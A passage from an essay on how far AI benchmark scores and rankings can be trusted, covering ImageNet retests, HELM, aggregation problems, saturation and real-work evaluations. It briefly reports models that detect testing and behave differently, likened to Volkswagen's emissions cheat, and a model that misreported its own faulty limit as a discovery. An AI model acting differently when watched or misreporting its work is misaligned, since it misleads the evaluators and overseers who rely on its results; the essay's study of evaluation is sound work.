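where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Take two classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5, and let every image have difficulty 0. They score 84 and 69 percent. Raise the difficulty to 0.5, and they score 69 and 50. Harder images lower both scores but can't reverse the order, because accuracy always rises with skill. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It depends on skill being a single quantity, and a ranking could easily change if one system were better at algebra and another at law.

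Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much bigger change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with categories deliberately unrelated to ImageNet's, choosing web images by their captions without anyone checking the labels. They trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly proportional on the two datasets.

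Salaudeen and Hardt infer that a different dataset could have led the field to the same designs. But all nine designs in their experiment had already succeeded on ImageNet. A design that failed there but would have done well on the new dataset might never have become known, and the experiment would have missed it. The experiment does show that the winners' success didn't depend on ImageNet's particular pictures or its clean labels.

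In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He accepts most of the critics' complaints and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He claims much less for benchmarks than a company does when it advertises a score, and the image-recognition evidence supports his claim well.

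Rankings become less reliable near the top. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) finds that ImageNet rankings are largely the same under different metrics but that finer comparisons depend on the metric. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against corrected labels and found that the original scores tracked the corrected ones closely among weaker models but less closely among the best. Some of the best models agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did.

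### Which gaps mean something

Chance alone can also reorder models with close scores. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the typical size of the error due to which questions happened to be on the test. At 80 percent accuracy, it is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.4 with 10,000.

The uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores depends on whether they answered the same questions. If they did, the effect of drawing easy or hard questions partly cancels out, and only the questions that exactly one model got right contribute to the gap. The table assumes that both models score around 80 percent and, in the last row, that exactly one model is right on a tenth of the questions.

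| | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 95 percent margin for one score | ±2.5 points | ±0.8 points |
| Gap needed, separate sets of questions | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Gap needed, same questions | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |

With 1,000 questions, a one-point lead could easily be luck, and a two- or three-point lead is meaningful only if the models answered the same questions. A five-point lead is very unlikely to be chance. With 10,000 questions, even a one-point lead is probably real if the models answered the same questions. Most articles in the census by Bean and colleagues did not report margins of error.

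These margins cover only random variation in which questions were drawn from one pool. The 14-point difference between Recht and colleagues' three test sets was far larger than any of these margins, and adding more photographs of the same kind would not have reduced it.

### Unequal preparation

The models in the ImageNet results all trained on the same data, which is usually not the case for language-model benchmarks. Developers of language models choose their own training text, and some prepare for the test more than others. This can distort the ranking, which is the part of a flawed score that Hardt's defense relies on.

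Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, every model on the same set of tasks similar to those in the tests. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

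The newer models seem to have become better at taking multiple-choice tests without gaining much more knowledge, and they had probably not just memorized the answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage when the researchers scored each model on which answer it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points.

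Before equal fine-tuning corrected the scores, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and an older family called Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterward, none of the three families did better than the others with the same amount of training computation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Equal fine-tuning makes sense for researchers who want to know which model is the better starting point. It is less useful to customers who will use the model as it comes, because good preparation for a task is part of what they are buying. Outsiders also can't freely fine-tune models that developers keep private, which include the strongest ones. Combining many tests into one ranking adds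 another kind of instability.

### Compass and certificate

How much these flaws matter depends on what someone does with the score. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes using a score to guide research from using it to certify that a system is ready for use. A researcher who wants to know whether a change helped only needs the score to move in the right direction, even if it is off by 14 points. Someone deciding whether a system is accurate enough for patients needs the score itself to be right and to predict what will happen in the clinic. Koyejo thinks neither side persuades the other because defenders of benchmarks usually have the first use in mind and critics the second.

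*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. Practitioners across settings used benchmarks to compare models. Academics generally thought them suitable for tracking research progress, but people in product development and policy often thought them inadequate for important decisions, including tests their own organizations had built for a specific task. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they suggest that many practitioners already treat scores as a starting point.

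Koyejo also points out that misleading scores harm different people in research than in product releases. A research team that follows a misleading score wastes a training run. When a company releases a system because of one, the harm falls mostly on users who had no say in the test. This comparison may understate the harm in research, since a benchmark that misleads a whole field can waste years of work, and Koyejo concedes that a bad benchmark can send everyone "up the wrong hill".

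The argument for using imperfect scores is much weaker for certification, which depends on how high a system scores and not just on how it ranks. In the ImageNet retest, models kept their ranking but their scores fell. A company can make up for a doubtful score by testing the system with its own staff first. A regulator often can't, and once it writes a passing mark into a rule, companies will train their systems to reach it. Regulators do certify medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo thinks we mostly don't yet know how to build such a certificate for open-ended AI systems.

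## Widening measurement: broader suites and tests that change

The third defense concedes that benchmarks leave out important things, and holds that researchers should measure more of those things and state what is still missing. Some critics recommend much the same. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe many metrics that went wrong, including essay-grading software that gives high marks to gibberish full of sophisticated words. They still recommend using metrics, but several at once, combined with qualitative accounts and with the involvement of the people a system affects, beginning with the choice of metrics.

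One of their cases shows how a second measurement can help. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to meet a target for emergency department waiting times. Some cancelled operations to free up staff, and some made patients wait in queues of ambulances. According to official figures, 90 percent of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had. The patients had no target to meet, so their answers were a useful check on the hospitals' figures.

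Thomas and Uminsky also argue that several metrics are harder to game than one. Their main example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria. This shows that a firm favored the idea, but not that gaming declined. They also warn against combining the metrics into a single score, as many leaderboards do.

### Stanford's HELM

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, put this reply into practice on a large scale. Their benchmark, HELM, starts from a taxonomy of what people might use a language model for and what they might want from it. The Stanford team then chose 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language, and seven metrics:

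- **Accuracy.** How often the model is right.
- **Calibration.** Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Robustness.** How well it copes with changes such as typos.
- **Fairness.** How well it copes with changes such as a different dialect.
- **Bias** and **toxicity** in the text it produces.
- **Efficiency.** How much time and computation it needs.

The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. It also ran 26 specialized scenarios on topics such as disinformation and copyright.

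Before HELM, the average model had public results on only 17.9 percent of the core scenarios. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0 percent for 30 models, all tested under the same conditions. This cost $38,001 in fees and took about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, so people who looked only at accuracy often missed little. But there were big exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a test of understanding stories, the third most accurate model fell from 72.6 to 38.9 percent when the researchers altered the text slightly. On HellaSwag, higher accuracy went with worse calibration. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown either problem.

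Liang and colleagues also list what HELM lacks, such as languages other than English and any metric for trustworthiness. This directly addresses steps three and four of the McNamara fallacy, because it is hard to treat something as nonexistent while listing it as missing. It also partly addresses Raji and colleagues' objection to benchmarks that claim to cover everything. But a team can list only the gaps it has thought of, and a company that advertises its rank has no reason to repeat the list.

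HELM now also comes in smaller versions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, uses HELM Lite because the full suite of 42 scenarios takes more computing power. HELM Lite has ten scenarios, covering general knowledge, science, medicine, law, stories, translation and mathematics. None is devoted to disinformation, bias or toxicity, so HELM Lite alone gives a narrower picture than the original. The paper also trains "cheating" models on the test questions of all ten scenarios. When every test set is public, cheating on ten takes little more ingenuity than cheating on one, which weakens the argument that several metrics are harder to game.

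### Why many scores don't make one ranking

Most people who consult a suite want to know which model is best, so its makers usually combine the scores. A common method is to calculate the share of rivals each model beats on each task, then average over the tasks. If there are only two models, and A beats B on two tasks and loses on a third, A averages 2/3 and B averages 1/3.

If models C and D are added, both lose to B on every task and to A on the first two, but they beat A on the third.

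| Share of rivals beaten | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 7/9 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and both newcomers are worse than B at everything. Before the newcomers were added, B's losses on the first two tasks counted against it as much as A's loss on the third counted against A. Now B still beats most of its rivals on the first two tasks, while A comes last on the third.

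This happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on HELM's world history questions by their average rank in accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding a 16th model, Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

Comparing models two at a time and counting each metric as one vote avoids this problem but can fail to produce an overall winner. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen 1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen 1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore lost to one of the others by two votes to one.

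The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such defects for every possible set of rankings, unless one voter always decides the result. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks in 2024 and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more a suite's tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more sensitive its overall ranking is to irrelevant changes. This is a problem for the third defense because diversity is the reason for building a wide suite. The rankings that held up so well in the ImageNet studies came from a single task.

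Gordienko and colleagues are more hopeful, because real metrics don't produce every possible set of rankings. Sometimes the models can be ordered, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Pairwise voting then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model doesn't reorder the others. This pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, so it is worth checking for but can't be assumed.

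Averaging raw scores also stops new entries from reversing the order of A and B. But then someone has to decide how many points of accuracy a second of waiting is worth, and a hospital and a games company will reasonably disagree. Publishing the scores separately, as Thomas and Uminsky recommend, lets each decide how to weigh them.

### How benchmarks wear out

Even a broad suite becomes less useful if all the best models get nearly the same scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this problem, known as saturation, in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the top model with the fifth-best and calculated

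saturation = exp(−*R*²)

where *R* is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. They found 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, meaning 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. They treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. If the top model scores 90 percent on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88, their method counts the questions as 100 and gives a saturation of about 0.82. With the usual standard error, *R* is about 4.5 and saturation is practically zero. When they tried the usual calculation on all 60 benchmarks, the order from least to most saturated stayed similar, but only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation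 band, out of five. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the figure of "nearly half".

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how saturation is calculated. Keeping test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, far too few to show that privacy doesn't help. Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing questions regularly but did not test whether this works.

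Saturation can also be a good sign, because if every leading model passes a valid test, the models may have mastered the task.

### Questions that models get wrong

Dynamic benchmarks are meant to stay useful by changing as models improve. In Dynabench, which Douwe Kiela and co-authors described in 2021, people write questions that the current model gets wrong. Developers use these questions to build a better model, and the cycle repeats.

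Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that repeatedly adding a model's errors to the data and retraining can stop working after three rounds. In their mathematical model, training always leaves a small error rate, *ε*, on whatever data the developers use. People find the cases the model gets wrong and add them to the data, and the developers train a new model on the mixture. After three rounds, the three models vote on each answer.

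The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, which is rare because each new model has trained on its predecessors' mistakes. If every question has a right answer and the starting data resemble the cases of interest, the error rate falls to roughly *ε*², up to a constant factor, or about 0.25 percent when *ε* is 5 percent. Further rounds may not lower it, because each new model can still make errors on a share *ε* of the growing mixture, and these may be cases that earlier models had learned to handle. Shirali and colleagues also saw progress stall in simulations on two popular datasets.

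They found a better design, in which the organizers run several such loops, combine the resulting models and use them to start another loop. This reduces the error to roughly *ε*³, or 0.0125 percent in the example, but is much more complicated to run.

The proof is a serious warning for anyone who plans to train models this way. It matters less for tests that use new questions only to score finished models, because those models don't learn from the questions. A related result does apply to scoring. If some official answers are wrong, people searching for a model's mistakes will keep finding questions that the model answered correctly but the answer key marks wrong. A test built from apparent failures can therefore fill up with questions whose official answers are wrong.

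### Competitions and fresh tasks

Organizers can also write new questions without looking for a model's weaknesses. First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, releases new problems in batches. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, want the field to rely much more on new tasks. They argue that a language model should be able to handle problems unlike any it has seen, so the greatest danger is that it has already seen the test. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Competitions limit this risk because many teams attempt a new task at the same time, before a deadline.

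All of them worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they had an interest in the conclusion. But they are candid about how often competitions go wrong. In one, contestants had to find simulated alien signals hidden in real radio-telescope data. Both the files' timestamps and a tiny rounding difference revealed the answers. The rounding differed because the code that made the fake signals used less precise numbers than the real recordings. Careful organizers had missed both clues. A large group of competitors is good at finding such leaks, which is an advantage over a benchmark that only its makers have inspected.

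If a test of fresh tasks can be used only once, nobody can rerun it exactly. Sculley and colleagues accept this, and would give up reproducibility where it conflicts with a trustworthy result. That loses part of what Donoho thought made machine learning advance so fast. It also makes progress harder to track, since a higher score this year may only mean that the questions were easier, as happened with the new ImageNet test sets. Organizers could reuse some old questions to compare the years, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

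### Stricter scoring and real work

A stricter metric can also make a benchmark more informative by separating models that had looked almost equal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On single tries, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their scores ranged more widely, from 80.5 to 92.4 percent, and averaged 85.8 percent.

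Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The lower figure still matters to a company that wants to run thousands of steps without supervision. But it doesn't measure how reliable models are on everyday questions, because the Google team kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed and whose failure would look absurd. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is now also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more such tasks, which is close to Dynabench's original idea.

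The research group Epoch AI brought testing closer to actual work by giving models the jobs its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and reported this as a discovery about the models it was testing. A test that only compares final answers with a key would probably not have revealed that kind of mistake.

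Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. An index can also hide differences between models that its components reveal. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

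These results support wider measurement, but they come from one small organization's tasks. The choice of work can also decide which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they judged it bad at software engineering. They picked fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A suite with more software tasks might have had a different winner, so even a broader suite requires a decision about which work should count.

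### Can more measurement fix measurement?

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think all these improvements miss the larger problem. They accept that harder questions, hidden data and frequent updates are necessary, but call them "a first-order solution to a second-order problem". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers compete on the tests that regulators and customers use, so they train their models to do well on them.
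2. Models can adapt to a test without anyone instructing them to, and some can tell when someone is testing them.
3. Every test therefore loses value under enough pressure, including whatever replaces it.
4. Oversight that only replaces worn-out tests will always be catching up.

They compare the danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. More laboratory tests might not have helped, because the software could have detected those too. Similarly, HELM results could still mislead people about a model that behaves differently in use, even with twice as many scenarios.

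This is a strong objection to relying on pre-release tests, however many there are, but a much weaker objection to measurement itself. Gasser and colleagues want regulators to use several metrics, monitor systems after release, and watch for signs that a metric is failing, such as high scores that don't lead to better real-world results. They also want every major evaluation to expire unless someone shows that it still works. Nearly all of this requires more measurement, including measurement of the tests themselves, which the saturation index can help with despite its faults.

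Their own closing example also supports this. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because the instruments used to check it were badly calibrated. Nobody had made an effective independent check, which would have been another measurement. More readings from the faulty instruments would have been useless.

Measurement can't supply one part of their proposal, which is deciding what counts as harm and who has the right to raise it. They imagine a platform that rewards "user engagement" and ends up promoting divisive posts. Measuring engagement better wouldn't help, so they would have engineers, outside researchers and affected users meet regularly to ask who is being harmed. The group might well ask for a new metric, but someone has to notice the harm before anyone can measure it.
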